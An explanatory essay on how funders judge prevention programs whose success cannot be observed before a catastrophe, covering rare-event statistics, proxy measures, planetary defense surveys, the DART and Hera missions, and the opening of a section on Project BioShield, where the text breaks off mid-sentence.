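# How funders assess research programs whose success cannot be observed before the catastrophe

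## Why the success of prevention research cannot be observed in time

Governments, charities and companies fund prevention research to stop disasters or reduce the harm they do. It includes telescope surveys for asteroids heading toward Earth, vaccines against biological attack, laboratories that watch for new epidemics, and alignment research, which is work on making AI systems pursue the goals their developers and users intend. These disasters are rare, and some have never happened. Funders still have to decide every year or two which projects to renew, expand or stop, usually without knowing whether earlier funding made any difference.

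An output is what a program directly produces, such as doses of vaccine in a warehouse. An outcome is the result the program exists to produce, here fewer deaths in an attack. A proxy measure is something a funder can observe now and use in place of the outcome, such as antibody levels in vaccinated volunteers. Counterfactual impact is the difference between what happened with the funding and what would have happened without it. If another agency would have bought the same doses anyway, the counterfactual impact is close to zero, however good the vaccine is. A theory of change is the stated chain of steps from money to outcome: the money buys doses, the doses stay potent, health workers hand them out in time, people take them, and fewer people die. Funders cannot observe most of these steps until an attack happens.

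### What a prevented disaster is worth

The yearly value of a prevention program is roughly the loss from the disaster times the fall in its probability:

value = L × (p₀ − p₁)

L is the loss if the disaster happens, p₀ its yearly probability without the program, and p₁ its yearly probability with it. (Some programs, vaccine stockpiles among them, mainly reduce L. The value is then p × (L₀ − L₁), which is no easier to observe.)

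Suppose a disaster would cost $100 billion and has a 1 percent chance of happening each year. A program that halves the chance is worth $500 million a year, while one that reduces it to 0.99 percent is worth $10 million. If each program costs $50 million a year, only the first is worth funding. But funders can't observe the probabilities directly, and watching for ten years would hardly help, because a decade passes without disaster about 90 percent of the time at a yearly risk of 1 percent and about 95 percent of the time at half that risk.

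### How long a funder would have to wait

The easier task is to rule out the old risk altogether. If the yearly chance is 1 percent, the chance of n quiet years in a row is 0.99ⁿ. That falls below 5 percent when n reaches ln 0.05 / ln 0.99, or about 298, so it takes roughly 300 quiet years to reject a 1 percent risk at 95 percent confidence. Surgeons use the same arithmetic for complications they have not yet seen. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) gives a shortcut in which the upper limit of the 95 percent confidence interval is 3/n after n cases without the event. By that rule, a program with fifty quiet years behind it can exclude only risks above about 6 percent a year.

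Telling a halved risk from the original one takes far longer. Treat the number of disasters in T years as a Poisson count, the standard model for rare independent events, with a mean of 0.01T at the old rate and 0.005T at the new one. The working goes like this:

1. The square root of a Poisson count has a standard deviation of about ½, whatever the mean.
2. A one-sided test at the 5 percent level needs a margin of 1.645 standard deviations. An 80 percent chance of detecting a real fall needs another 0.842. Together that makes 2.487 standard deviations, or 1.243 on the square-root scale.
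3. The gap between the two rates on that scale is √(0.01T) − √(0.005T), which equals 0.0293√T.
4. Setting 0.0293√T equal to 1.243 gives √T = 42.4, so T is about 1,800 years.

An exact Poisson calculation gives a slightly longer wait of 1,944 years. Over that time, about nineteen disasters would occur at the old rate and about ten at the halved rate. The analyst would declare success if they counted twelve or fewer.

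Both figures are optimistic because they assume that the funder knows the original rate exactly and that it stays constant for 1,800 years. If the funder also had to estimate that rate by counting disasters, the same method would need about 3,600 years of records before the program and another 3,600 after it. The waiting time is inversely proportional to the risk, so for a once-in-a-decade disaster the 1,800 years falls to 180, which is still several times the length of a career.

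With so little data, a funder's conclusion depends almost entirely on prior judgment. A funder who began with even odds that a program had halved a 1 percent annual risk would be only about 51 percent confident after ten years without a catastrophe. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, a statistics paper on estimating the probability of events that have not yet occurred, argues for stating that judgment openly. Supposedly neutral starting assumptions can lead to conflicting recommendations, and a deliberately cautious upper bound can distort a decision based on it. If the true annual risk were 1 percent, a funder who used the 6 percent upper bound from fifty years without a catastrophe in the value formula would calculate six times the true value of halving the risk.

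For common disasters, researchers can estimate the benefit of prevention by pooling data from many places. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, did this for American floods, storms, fires and earthquakes. Their records covered US counties in the three years before each presidential election, and 95 percent of those records included at least one event that caused $50,000 or more of damage. Comparing damage with earlier federal preparedness spending, they estimated that each dollar spent on preparedness avoided about $7 of damage within a single election cycle and about $15 in all. The $15 is an average over projects the government had already picked, so an additional project would probably return less. Still, it is an estimate of an outcome based on thousands of observations, which researchers cannot collect for asteroid impacts because they have only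 one Earth to observe.

### Missing comparisons and shared credit

Disasters are rare, and even when one occurs in time to test a program, the funder may learn little because nobody sees what the same disaster would have done without the program. In the late 1990s the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) ran Project Impact, which gave communities grants of $500,000 or $1 million to prepare for disasters. In February 2001 an earthquake struck the Puget Sound area, and observers credited the program with helping to limit the damage. According to Healy and Malhotra, the Bush administration cancelled the program that same day. Whether the observers were right depends on how much damage the earthquake would have done without the grants, which nobody could observe.

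For threats to humanity as a whole, the comparison cannot be made even in principle. *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions* (NunoSempere, 2026) reviews ten ways of valuing work against existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or a comparable permanent loss. It rates randomized trials "impossible", since nobody can start several worlds and treat only some of them. A comparison is sometimes possible for intermediate outcomes. For example, a fellowship that trains safety researchers could compare the later work of applicants who barely got in with that of applicants who barely missed. That would measure the fellowship's effect on careers, but its effect on the risk would still be a guess.

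Credit is also shared. Suppose stopping a $100 billion epidemic takes a laboratory that spots the virus, a company that makes the vaccine and a ministry that distributes it, and the effort fails if any one of them is missing. Each can truthfully report that without its work the whole $100 billion would have been lost, so the three reports add up to $300 billion of benefit. The Shapley value, a method from game theory, corrects this by averaging each party's contribution over every order in which the parties could have joined, which here gives each a third of the $100 billion. Calculating it requires knowing what every possible subset of the parties would have achieved alone. NunoSempere therefore ranked it as "even more impossible" than a trial and settled for a rough correction, which marks an estimate down according to how many people or steps the result depends on.

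How much a funder can eventually learn depends on the kind of disaster. A smallpox attack on a modern city may never happen, in which case the people who paid for the vaccine will never see how well it would have worked in one. Other disasters happen once. Any survivors can then see whether the equipment worked, but the money has already been spent, and a single event is little evidence of whether the program had lowered the odds. Evaluators are best placed when a disaster arrives in a milder form, as COVID-19 did for those who had scored countries on their readiness for something worse. Even then the test is partial, since a system that copes with a moderate shock may fail under a severe one.

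### What funders look at instead

Because the outcome is hidden, funders fall back on substitutes, and each of them settles a narrower question.

| Substitute | Question a funder can settle with it | Question that stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy measure | Has something changed that the theory of change links to the outcome? | Does the link hold in a real disaster? |
| Milestone | Did the team finish the promised work on time? | Was the work worth finishing? |
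| Test or exercise | Do the equipment and staff perform in rehearsal? | Would they perform in conditions nobody rehearsed? |
| Expert panel | Do specialists think the work is sound and relevant? | Are the specialists right? |
| Audit | Did the money go where it should, and do the records back the claims? | Was the plan any good? |
| Forecast | How likely do informed people think the disaster, or a step toward it, is? | Are their long-range probabilities accurate? |
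| Retrospective review | What did past grants produce, and would it have happened anyway? | Did any of it lower the risk? |

Some proxy measures are much closer to the outcome than others. Counting asteroids is unusually close, because astronomers can predict the path of an asteroid they have found and tracked. Proxies in biosecurity are less close. In the online discussion *Why isn’t there a charity evaluator for longtermist projects?* (longtermist projects are aimed at the far future), a researcher working on early detection of pandemics listed measures a team can check right away, such as how well it identifies known viruses in genetic sequencing data. A critic replied with a list of what a funder would still have to guess: whether the next catastrophic pandemic will come from a known pathogen, whether a slightly better detector would catch a threat that others would miss, how much early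 warning reduces the harm, and how large the risk was to begin with. If each of those four guesses is too high by a factor of two, the final estimate is sixteen times too high.

Another participant in the same discussion did the multiplication anyway, measuring projects in "microdooms", each a one-in-a-million cut in the chance of existential catastrophe. A campaign for a law on AI training came out at 400 microdooms, assuming a 4 percent chance that the law would pass and a 1 percent cut in risk if it did. A year of work by an average trainee alignment researcher came out at 1.6. The participant called both estimates terrible but better than nothing, which seems fair. Putting numbers on a theory of change helps two people see which step they disagree about, but the resulting estimate is too uncertain to use for ranking grants. When NunoSempere modeled technical AI safety research as a whole,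 the estimated cost of cutting existential risk by a hundredth of a percentage point ranged from $1.8 million to $1.25 billion, and the organization that had commissioned the work doubted several of the inputs.

The Government Performance and Results Act of 1993 was the first statute to require most US federal agencies to set goals, measure performance and report to Congress, according to the Congressional Research Service. Under Title 31 of the U.S. Code, *Money and Finance*, each agency must publish an annual performance plan with goals in "objective, quantifiable, and measurable form". The U.S. Code's *Federal Government and agency performance plans* (2011) distinguishes output measures, which record activity or effort, from outcome measures, which compare a program's results with its purpose. Where measurable goals are not feasible, the White House budget office may let an agency describe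 in words what a minimally effective program and a successful one would look like, precisely enough for an outsider to tell which description the program meets, or explain why it cannot state a goal in any form.

Research agencies struggled with this from the start. *Evaluating Federal Research Programs* (1999), by a National Academies committee, reports that participants disagreed about whether agencies should be able to put yearly numbers on the useful results of even basic research. It recommended that experts review the quality of the research, its relevance to the agency's mission and its leadership. A 2024 amendment added a legal duty to review each year whether programs contributed to the agency's goals as planned. *Government Performance Management* (2026), by Congress's audit office, the GAO, found that none of the four agencies it examined, including the Department of Homeland Security,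 had fully put the new reviews into practice.

When a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. This is Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, and it can also affect any measure that funding depends on. Suppose a company judges building managers by how fast everyone gets out in a fire drill. The managers start announcing drills in advance, people wait by the doors with their coats on, and the times improve, but in a real fire the building empties no faster than before. Prevention programs are especially exposed to this problem because the catastrophe that would reveal the gap between measured and real performance may be centuries away.

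### Who rewards prevention, and who checks the plan

The outcomes of prevention are even harder for voters to see than for funders. Healy and Malhotra compared federal disaster spending with county results in the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. They looked at changes within each county and controlled for nationwide swings. Raising relief spending from $1 to $10 per person was associated with a gain of about 0.77 percentage points for the president's party, or roughly one extra vote for every $27,000. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect on the vote. From 1985 to 2004, the government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

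It is less clear why voters behave this way. One explanation Healy and Malhotra suggested, but did not test directly, is that people cannot picture the damage that preparedness averted. They found that voters ignored even projects that began and ended within one presidential term, which counts against the theory that voters credit the wrong president. They also found that voters rewarded relief only when it went to individuals as direct payments. Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, dispute the conclusion that voters do not want prevention. In their 2021 survey of 2,932 American adults, 69 percent said they would put prevention ahead of relief, and 20 percent said the reverse. They suspect that voters rarely hear about prevention spending, while relief follows a disaster already in the news.

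The two studies can both be right, since one measured votes and the other measured stated preferences. *Natural disasters and voter gratitude* (Morvan and Paty, 2023) found the same voting pattern in French municipalities, where prevention plans reduced the effect of disasters on local budgets but voters did not reward mayors for them. On either study's findings, officials have little electoral incentive to make prevention effective, because they gain few votes if it works and probably lose few if it doesn't.

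That leaves room for plans that mainly reassure. In his 1999 book *Mission Improbable*, the sociologist Lee Clarke studied how companies and governments planned for nuclear meltdowns, giant oil spills and nuclear war. He called many of these plans "fantasy documents", meaning that they had no real chance of working but served as symbols of control. His interest in oil began after the Exxon Valdez spill of 1989, when he found in the public library of Valdez, Alaska, that the town had a plan for nuclear attack but none for a large oil spill.

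Clarke described the oil industry's spill plans in an essay for the University of Chicago Press, *Lee Clarke on the Disaster Response—or Lack Thereof—in the Gulf*. The industry claimed it could handle a spill of 8.4 million gallons. In its example of a 4,000-barrel spill, skimmers would pick up 1,000 barrels, another 1,000 would disperse, 400 would evaporate or weather away, and crews would recover 1,500 of the 1,600 that reached the shore. The remaining 100 barrels, 2.5 percent of the spill, would escape. Clarke counted a recovery rate of 20 percent as success, and by his account no response to a spill on open water had ever reached it. The planners had taken assumptions from small spills in sheltered water, where cleanup can work, and applied them to large spills with little change. Government agencies approved the plans without requiring realistic tests of the equipment.

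Clarke picked striking cases, so his book can't be used to estimate what share of disaster plans are fantasies. But the Alaskan documents would have passed most of the checks in the table above, because they existed, they contained numbers, and officials had reviewed and signed them. A trial of the skimmers on rough open water would have been harder to pass.

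## Planetary defense: counting asteroids and testing a deflection

Planetary defense means finding asteroids and comets that could hit Earth, and preparing to deflect them or protect the people in their path. Its funders can check part of the danger directly. Once astronomers have tracked an asteroid long enough to determine its orbit, they can calculate where it will be for decades ahead. If its path misses Earth, they can rule out an impact over that period, and the risk from unseen asteroids falls by an amount they can estimate.

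Astronomers once counted Apophis, an asteroid about 370 meters wide, among the most hazardous asteroids known. They have since ruled out an impact for the next 100 years, according to *NASA's Implementation and Management of Its Planetary Defense Strategy* (2025), an audit by NASA's Office of Inspector General. Apophis will still pass within 20,000 miles of Earth in April 2029.

Several organizations help determine whether a newly sighted asteroid could hit Earth. Survey telescopes photograph the sky repeatedly to find points of light that move. The Minor Planet Center in Boston collects the observations and computes an approximate orbit. Other telescopes then observe the asteroid, and the Center for NEO Studies at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory calculates a precise orbit and checks for possible impacts over the next century. (NEO stands for near-Earth object, an asteroid or comet that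 comes within 30 million miles of Earth's orbit.) When an asteroid is close enough for radar, a few minutes of radar observation can make its orbit precise enough for astronomers to predict encounters with Earth up to 400 years ahead.

An asteroid on course to hit Earth in 2060 will hit whether or not it is in the catalog, unless somebody deflects it. The catalog is therefore an output, and its effect on the outcome depends on what people would do with a warning. But nearly every calculation rules out an impact, and governments then know that they do not need to prepare for that asteroid.

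### How astronomers estimate what they have not found

Survey completeness is the estimated share of all asteroids above a given size that astronomers have found. Astronomers can count the asteroids they have found, but they must estimate the total. In the basic method, which NASA OIG describes in a footnote, they count the asteroids in one portion of the sky and use that count to estimate the whole population.

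The first is to work out sizes. An ordinary telescope measures brightness, and astronomers convert it to a diameter with this formula:

D = (1,329 km / √p) × 10^(−H/5)

D is the diameter, p is the fraction of sunlight the surface reflects, and H is the asteroid's brightness at a standard distance, on a scale where higher numbers are fainter. With H = 22 and a typical p of 0.14, D is about 140 meters. A very dark asteroid with the same H and a p of 0.05 would be about 240 meters wide, and a bright one with a p of 0.25 would be about 105. Some asteroids therefore end up in the wrong size class.

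The second step is to measure how often a survey finds asteroids already in the catalog. If a new survey detects 2,000 asteroids in a size class and the catalog already lists 900 of them, the catalog would appear to be 45 percent complete. Biologists estimate fish populations in much the same way, by marking some fish, releasing them and counting how many of the next catch carry a mark.

The third step corrects for the fact that some asteroids are much easier to see than others. The easy ones turn up in both the old catalog and the new survey, which makes the catalog look more complete than it is. Here is an invented population in which half the asteroids are easy to see and half are hard:

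| | Easy to see | Hard to see | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| True number | 10,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| Already in the catalog | 8,000 | 1,000 | 9,000 |
| Seen by the new survey | 4,000 | 500 | 4,500 |
| Seen by the survey and already in the catalog | 3,200 | 50 | 3,250 |

The catalog is 45 percent complete, but the estimate from repeat sightings is 72 percent (3,250 out of 4,500). To correct the estimate, astronomers run a simulated population of asteroids through a model of the telescope that includes where it pointed and how clear the sky was. Suppose the survey catches 40 percent of the easy asteroids and 5 percent of the hard ones in the model. Dividing the 4,000 easy asteroids detected by 0.40 and the 500 hard ones by 0.05 gives 10,000 of each, which matches the true population.

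The estimate is weakest for asteroids that a telescope rarely detects, such as those that spend most of their time in the direction of the Sun. If the modeled chance of detecting one of these asteroids were 4 percent, the same detections would raise their estimated number to 12,500 and lower the estimated completeness to 40 percent.

### The risk that remains

Suppose astronomers have found a share C of the asteroids in a size class, and none of those is on course to hit Earth. If the undiscovered asteroids are as dangerous on average as the known ones, the remaining risk is (1 − C) times the original risk.

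If there are about 25,000 near-Earth asteroids at least 140 meters across and one hits Earth about every 20,000 years, each carries an average risk of about 1 in 500 million a year. Ruling out an impact by one of them lowers the estimated total risk by that amount.

| Completeness | Yearly chance of an impact by an unknown asteroid | Chance over a century |
|---|---|---|
| 0 percent | 1 in 20,000 | 0.50 percent |
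| 24 percent (September 2014) | 1 in 26,000 | 0.38 percent |
| 45 percent (April 2025) | 1 in 36,000 | 0.27 percent |
| 90 percent (the legal target) | 1 in 200,000 | 0.05 percent |

A funder who waited for impacts would need about 60,000 years without one to rule out an annual risk of 1 in 20,000, according to the 3/n rule that surgeons use. A telescope survey can rule out most of that risk within a few decades.

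The table shows the risk of a surprise impact, not the number of impacts prevented. With a 90 percent complete catalog, the chance that it included an asteroid due to hit this century would be about 0.45 percent. If governments deflected such an asteroid half the time, the survey and the deflection together would cut the chance of an impact by a little over 0.2 percentage points. No survey can determine that deflection success rate.

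### From 1 kilometer to 140 meters

In 1998 NASA and Congress agreed on a goal of finding 90 percent of near-Earth asteroids larger than 1 kilometer within ten years. An asteroid of about that size could do damage worldwide. NASA met the goal a few years late. In 2011, astronomers using data from the WISE infrared space telescope estimated that 981 such asteroids existed, of which surveys had found 911, or 93 percent.

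The percentage found depended almost as much on the estimated total as on the discoveries. In 1992, a NASA-sponsored group had estimated that about 2,100 asteroids this large cross Earth's orbit, give or take a factor of two. By that estimate, the same 911 discoveries would have been 43 percent of the total. NASA was right to use the later estimate because it was better, but a funder looking only at the percentage could not have told how much of the progress came from finding asteroids and how much from revising the estimate.

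As NASA neared its first goal, it asked a team of specialists whether it was worth looking for smaller asteroids. Their 2003 study compared the cost of various ground and space telescopes with the deaths and damage that each could help avoid. The team recommended finding 90 percent of the potentially hazardous asteroids over 140 meters, which would cost between $236 million and $397 million depending on the system. They estimated that this would reduce the average toll from about 300 casualties a year to fewer than 30. These averages come mostly from rare impacts that would kill enormous numbers of people.

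The team stopped counting an asteroid toward the statistical risk once astronomers knew its orbit. This assumption favors the survey, because a known asteroid on a collision course can still kill people. But the case for the survey does not depend heavily on it. Even if warnings led to a successful response only one time in ten, the survey would save about 27 people a year on average, and the catalog would stay useful for decades.

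The team also recommended that future goals state how much risk a survey should eliminate. Congress instead based its goal on a count in the George E. Brown, Jr. Near-Earth Object Survey Act of 2005, which gave NASA until 2020 to detect 90 percent of near-Earth objects of 140 meters or more. A count is easier to check, but it gives a 150-meter asteroid the same weight as a 5-kilometer one. A catalog with 95 percent of 1,000 large asteroids and 43 percent of 24,000 smaller ones would be 45 percent complete, even though the survey would already have eliminated most of the risk of a global catastrophe.

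NASA missed the deadline. It had found an estimated 24 percent of these objects by September 2014 and 45 percent by April 2025, according to NASA OIG. Annual discoveries fell from nearly 500 in 2014 to about 400 in 2024. If the total is 25,000, NASA needs about 11,000 more discoveries to reach 90 percent, which would take until the early 2050s at 400 a year.

### What the auditors checked

The Inspector General has audited this work twice. In 2014 the auditors found one program executive managing what they called a fragmented and loosely structured set of research activities. They recommended creating a formal program and putting partnerships with other agencies and countries in writing. NASA used the report to justify setting up its Planetary Defense Coordination Office in January 2016 and has since signed agreements with four federal agencies.

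The second audit ran from June 2024 to May 2025. The auditors read NASA's plans, budgets and internal studies, along with the scientific literature, and interviewed officials at NASA headquarters, the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, the Minor Planet Center, two observatories and FEMA. They then compared NASA's planetary defense strategy with seven practices that the GAO recommends for work involving several agencies, such as naming who is responsible and setting measurable goals.

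They found progress in discoveries, space missions, warning procedures and cooperation, but the office still had only one full-time civil servant, as the program had in 2014, with help from a contractor and part-time staff. NASA OIG's *Assessing NASA’s Strategy to Protect Earth from Hazardous Asteroids and Comets* explains that the number fell back to one when NASA's first planetary defense officer retired. By then the office had a budget of well over $100 million a year and 42 action items to oversee.

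NASA already knew about the staffing problem. Its policy office had drafted an independent assessment in July 2023 but never released it because the office expected pushback from the science directorate and agency leaders. Two months later, the planetary defense office wrote its own assessment and asked for more senior positions and a clearer division of work. Officials told the auditors that neither assessment had changed staffing, funding or authority.

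The auditors found little or no way to track progress on four of the strategy's eight goals. Some offices didn't know that the plan gave them a role. As an example of a well-written goal, the auditors quoted the 2005 target of finding 90 percent of large objects by 2020, which NASA had missed by half. The example was fair because the target was measurable, so NASA couldn't hide its failure. After another Inspector General's report in 2020 urged NASA to seek the money to meet the target, the agency committed to building a new space telescope. The strategy's goal to "increase NASA contributions to international cooperation" had no such measure, so failure to meet it could not be as visible.

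NASA OIG made six recommendations. NASA agreed with five and partly agreed with one:

| Recommendation | NASA's response | NASA's target date |
|---|---|---|
| Commit to stable funding for the NEO Surveyor telescope | Agreed, within a "balanced science portfolio" | November 2026 |
| Plan how existing ground telescopes will work with newer ones | Agreed, if Congress provides the money | November 2026 |
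| Write a detailed long-range roadmap | Agreed | March 2027 |
| Give the office a proper management structure | Agreed | March 2026 |
| Add metrics and progress tracking to the strategy | Agreed | March 2026 |
| Check that NASA's deep-space antennas can handle NEO Surveyor's data | Partly agreed | March 2026 |

The first response does not commit NASA to much, since competition from other science missions was one reason for the earlier funding gaps. The audit was a check on management. The auditors could show that nobody was in charge of a goal, but they did not try to estimate how much safer Earth had become, and their collaboration checklist would not have helped them do so.

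### NEO Surveyor and the Rubin Observatory

NASA is relying mainly on NEO Surveyor, an infrared space telescope, to reach 90 percent. Dark asteroids reflect little visible light, but sunlight warms them and they glow in the infrared. Infrared measurements also give better estimates of their size. From space, the telescope can look closer to the Sun than ground-based telescopes can, which should help with the asteroids that are hardest to count. NASA requires it to find at least two-thirds of potentially hazardous asteroids over 140 meters within five years, and aims for 90 percent within 12 years.

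In May 2021 NASA estimated that the mission would cost between $896 million and $991 million and launch in 2026. By November 2022 the estimate was $1.6 billion, with a launch no later than June 2028. NASA OIG attributes the increase and delay mainly to unstable funding. In fiscal year 2023, for example, the project needed $174.2 million and received $90 million. Managers postponed work on the spacecraft and had to renegotiate contracts, which alone added $136 million. As of March 2025 the project was within its revised budget but had no reserves left after allowing for known risks.

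A launch in June 2028 would put the 90 percent target around 2038 to 2040, about two decades after the legal deadline. NASA (2026) reported in October that the telescope's sunshade was ready. The sunshade keeps the telescope cold and carries 864 solar cells (Maglione, 2026, *Completato lo scudo solare del telescopio spaziale NEO Surveyor della NASA*). Engineers were inspecting it that month in a clean room at BAE Systems, which is building the spacecraft.

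In June 2025, scientists at the Vera C. Rubin Observatory in Chile announced that they had found 2,104 new asteroids, seven of them near Earth, in about ten hours of test observations. The observatory's main ten-year survey has now begun and should discover millions of asteroids, according to Supercluster's *The Vera Rubin Observatory Might Accidentally Save the World*. Most will be in the main belt between Mars and Jupiter, where they pose no threat, so the total will be a very poor measure of safety.

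NASA OIG expects the two telescopes to increase near-Earth detections tenfold, which would also create more follow-up work. NASA's main asteroid radar, at Goldstone in California, can observe only about 40 to 60 objects a year because it shares its antennas with spacecraft communications. Goldstone's largest antenna was due to close for maintenance from 2026 to 2028. A more powerful radar, at Arecibo in Puerto Rico, collapsed in 2020.

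### What a completeness figure leaves out

The 140-meter cutoff excludes most of the asteroids that are likely to hurt someone in the next century. In February 2013, a meteor 18 meters across exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk and injured more than 1,000 people. In July 2019, astronomers discovered an asteroid between 60 and 130 meters wide on the day it passed well inside the Moon's orbit. A year later, they found another, between 50 and 200 meters wide, only after it had passed. If the second had hit Earth, it could have released as much energy as 200 megatons of TNT and leveled buildings more than 20 kilometers away.

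A finished asteroid catalog would not cover comets that take thousands of years or longer to orbit the Sun. These comets spend nearly all that time too far away to see, so astronomers can't catalog them in advance and might have only months or a few years of warning when one appeared. They add little to the average risk because they are much rarer near Earth than asteroids.

The percentage also leaves out warning time. An asteroid found forty years before impact counts the same as one found four weeks before, though forty years might allow a deflection and four weeks would allow only an evacuation. A better measure would be the share of dangerous asteroids that surveys are likely to find at least, say, ten years before impact. Astronomers could estimate this share with the same simulations they use to estimate completeness.

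Even as the asteroid catalog becomes more complete, the ability to act on it might not improve. The National Academies has urged NASA to fly a practice mission that would reach an asteroid quickly and examine it. When the auditors reported in 2025, NASA had no new planetary defense mission planned after NEO Surveyor, and its projected budget for the field fell sharply after 2027. The White House had also proposed canceling a mission to study Apophis.

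### DART: a test on a harmless asteroid

NASA tested one method of deflection on September 26, 2022, when it crashed the DART spacecraft into Dimorphos, an asteroid about 151 meters wide that orbits a larger one called Didymos. Neither threatened Earth. The pair made a good target because telescopes on Earth could time Dimorphos's orbit before and after the crash. The same push would have been far harder to measure on a lone asteroid circling the Sun.

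NASA had set a 73-second change in the orbital period as the minimum for success, and expected a change of about 10 minutes. The orbit originally took 11 hours and 55 minutes, and DART shortened it by about 33 minutes. This was 27 times the minimum, which mostly reflects how low that minimum was. The 10-minute forecast is a more informative comparison, and the actual change was about three times as large.

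Most of the difference came from debris. The crash threw rock and dust into space, and the recoil pushed Dimorphos further in the direction of the impact. Scientists measure this with the momentum factor, β:

β = (M × Δv) / (m × v)

M is the mass of the asteroid and Δv its change in speed, while m and v are the mass and speed of the spacecraft. If β is 1, the debris added nothing. If it is 2, the debris contributed as much as the spacecraft did. A rough calculation for DART goes like this:

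1. The spacecraft had a mass of 580 kilograms and hit at 6.1 kilometers per second, so its momentum was about 3.5 million kg·m/s.
2. Dimorphos orbited about 1.2 kilometers from the center of Didymos, at roughly 17.5 centimeters per second.
3. For a small push along a circular orbit, the percentage change in speed is a third of the percentage change in the orbital period. The period fell by 4.6 percent, so the speed changed by about 1.5 percent, or 2.7 millimeters per second.
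4. A sphere 151 meters wide with a density of 2,400 kilograms per cubic meter has a mass of about 4.3 billion kilograms. Multiplied by the change in speed, that gives 11.7 million kg·m/s.
5. Dividing 11.7 by 3.5 gives a β of about 3.3.

The DART team made a fuller calculation in 2023 that allowed for the angle of the impact, and obtained a β of 3.6 at the same density. But nobody had measured the mass of Dimorphos, so the team's estimate of β ranged from 2.2 to 4.9 for densities between 1,500 and 3,300 kilograms per cubic meter. Michael Küppers, project scientist for the European follow-up mission Hera, said in Astronomy Now's *Hera closes in on the asteroid DART impacted* (2026) that scientists need the mass to know how efficient the impact was.

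### What Hera has found

Hera reached the two asteroids in the autumn of 2026, and the European Space Agency (ESA) released its first detailed images of Dimorphos on November 25. Astronomy Now's *NASA’s spacecraft impact left stadium-sized crater in asteroid, ESA’s Hera reveals* (2026) describes a crater almost as wide as Dimorphos. Dimorphos used to keep the same face toward Didymos, as the Moon does toward Earth, but it is now tumbling. Hundreds of previously unknown boulders are moving around the pair. The far side of Dimorphos and the surface of Didymos look much as they did before.

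Before Hera arrived, scientists disagreed about whether the crash had left a crater, changed the asteroid's shape or done neither. Hera's principal investigator, Patrick Michel, said the answer was "all three at once" (Greenwood, 2026, *First Images Reveal Results of NASA’s Asteroid-Smashing Mission*). One face is now a flat crater, and the rest is unchanged.

The damage matters for anyone planning a real deflection, because breaking up an asteroid could turn one dangerous object into many. Küppers told Astronomy Now that "something a bit heavier or faster than DART may have destroyed the asteroid". Judged only by the change in orbit, DART was a great success, and a larger spacecraft would have seemed an obvious improvement. Only a second mission, four years later, revealed how drastically DART had altered its target.

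Hera was due to move closer in December 2026 and to release two small satellites in January 2027, one of which will use radar to look inside Dimorphos. The radar data and the mass together should explain why β was so high. Scientists could then check whether their impact models reproduce the crater, the tumbling and the change of orbit together, which is a much harder test than matching one number.

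Even a good explanation will apply only partly to another asteroid. Dimorphos seems to be a loose pile of rubble. A solid asteroid might throw off less debris and move less, while a weaker one might break apart. Size matters even more. An asteroid 500 meters wide with the same density as Dimorphos has about 36 times its mass, so an identical crash with the same β would change its speed by less than a tenth of a millimeter per second.

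Warning time also limits what a deflection can do. An asteroid pushed slightly along its orbit around the Sun drifts from where it would otherwise have been by roughly three times the change in speed multiplied by the time elapsed. If its speed changes by 2.7 millimeters per second, it takes about 25 years to drift by one Earth radius. A DART-sized spacecraft could therefore save Earth from an asteroid like Dimorphos with a few decades of warning, but probably not with five years. Because protection depends on both finding asteroids early and being able to deflect them, neither the asteroid survey nor the deflection test is enough to measure it alone.

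### Testing the warning system

In December 2024 a NASA-funded telescope discovered 2024 YR4, an asteroid about 60 meters wide. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory's monitoring system identified a possible impact with Earth on December 22, 2032. NASA's rules require a formal notice when an object larger than 10 meters has at least a 1 percent chance of impact. The probability passed that level in January 2025, and NASA notified the US government. It also notified the United Nations in its role as coordinator of an international warning network. The estimate peaked at about 3 percent in February, and within days further observations reduced it to almost zero.

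An asteroid's estimated chance of impact normally rises and then suddenly falls if the asteroid is going to miss. Early observations leave a long band of places where the asteroid might be on a given date. Suppose the band is 1.3 million kilometers long and Earth, which is about 13,000 kilometers wide, lies inside it. If every position is equally likely, the chance of an impact is 1 percent. When new observations shorten the band to 430,000 kilometers and Earth is still inside, the chance rises to 3 percent. If the next observations leave Earth outside the band, the chance drops to zero.

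This was a real test of the first half of the system. NASA had no official notification procedure at the time of the 2014 audit, and a decade later it had one that worked under public attention. Still, the telescope found 2024 YR4 two days after its closest approach to Earth. The asteroid prompted the most serious alert in years, but at 60 meters it was too small to count toward the 90 percent target Congress had set for NASA.

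NASA and FEMA rehearse the response to an asteroid threat in tabletop exercises. They held five between April 2013 and 2024, and participants publish a report on the weaknesses after each one. According to NASA's Office of Inspector General, these reports have led to changes. For example, the first recommended an official working group on near-Earth objects, and the government now has one. Space agencies also practice together, most recently at a conference in May 2025, where they prepared recommendations for dealing with an imaginary asteroid.

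In the April 2024 exercise, nearly 100 participants considered a hypothetical asteroid with a 72 percent chance of hitting Earth in 14 years. They reported that it was unclear how leaders would decide what to do or how much risk they would accept, and that space agencies were not ready to launch the necessary missions quickly. They also doubted that governments could sustain the effort for 14 years through changes of leadership and annual budgets, a concern that NEO Surveyor's funding history suggests was justified.

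## Project BioShield and BARDA: buying medicines for attacks that have not happened

NASA could test a deflection on an asteroid that threatened nobody, but doctors would have to infect volunteers with a disease that might kill them to run a similar test of a drug for inhaled anthrax or smallpox. The US government still buys such drugs, which it calls medical countermeasures. The term also covers vaccines and devices for biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear emergencies.

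The program grew out of the anthrax attacks of September and October 2001, when contaminated mail made 22 people ill and killed five. Officials wanted new vaccines and treatments, but drug companies saw no market for them. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Project BioShield Act*, industry representatives said the diseases were too rare to justify spending hundreds of millions of dollars on a new treatment.

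### A guaranteed buyer

The Project BioShield Act of July 2004 allowed the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) to agree to buy a product up to eight years before it expected delivery, a limit Congress later raised to ten. The contract fixed the price and the number of doses. Congress had already set aside $5.593 billion for ten years of purchases, instead of voting on the money each year.

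The guarantee protected companies from the risk that nobody would buy a finished product. They still carried the risk that development would fail, because HHS normally paid only on delivery. A company's expected profit was roughly:

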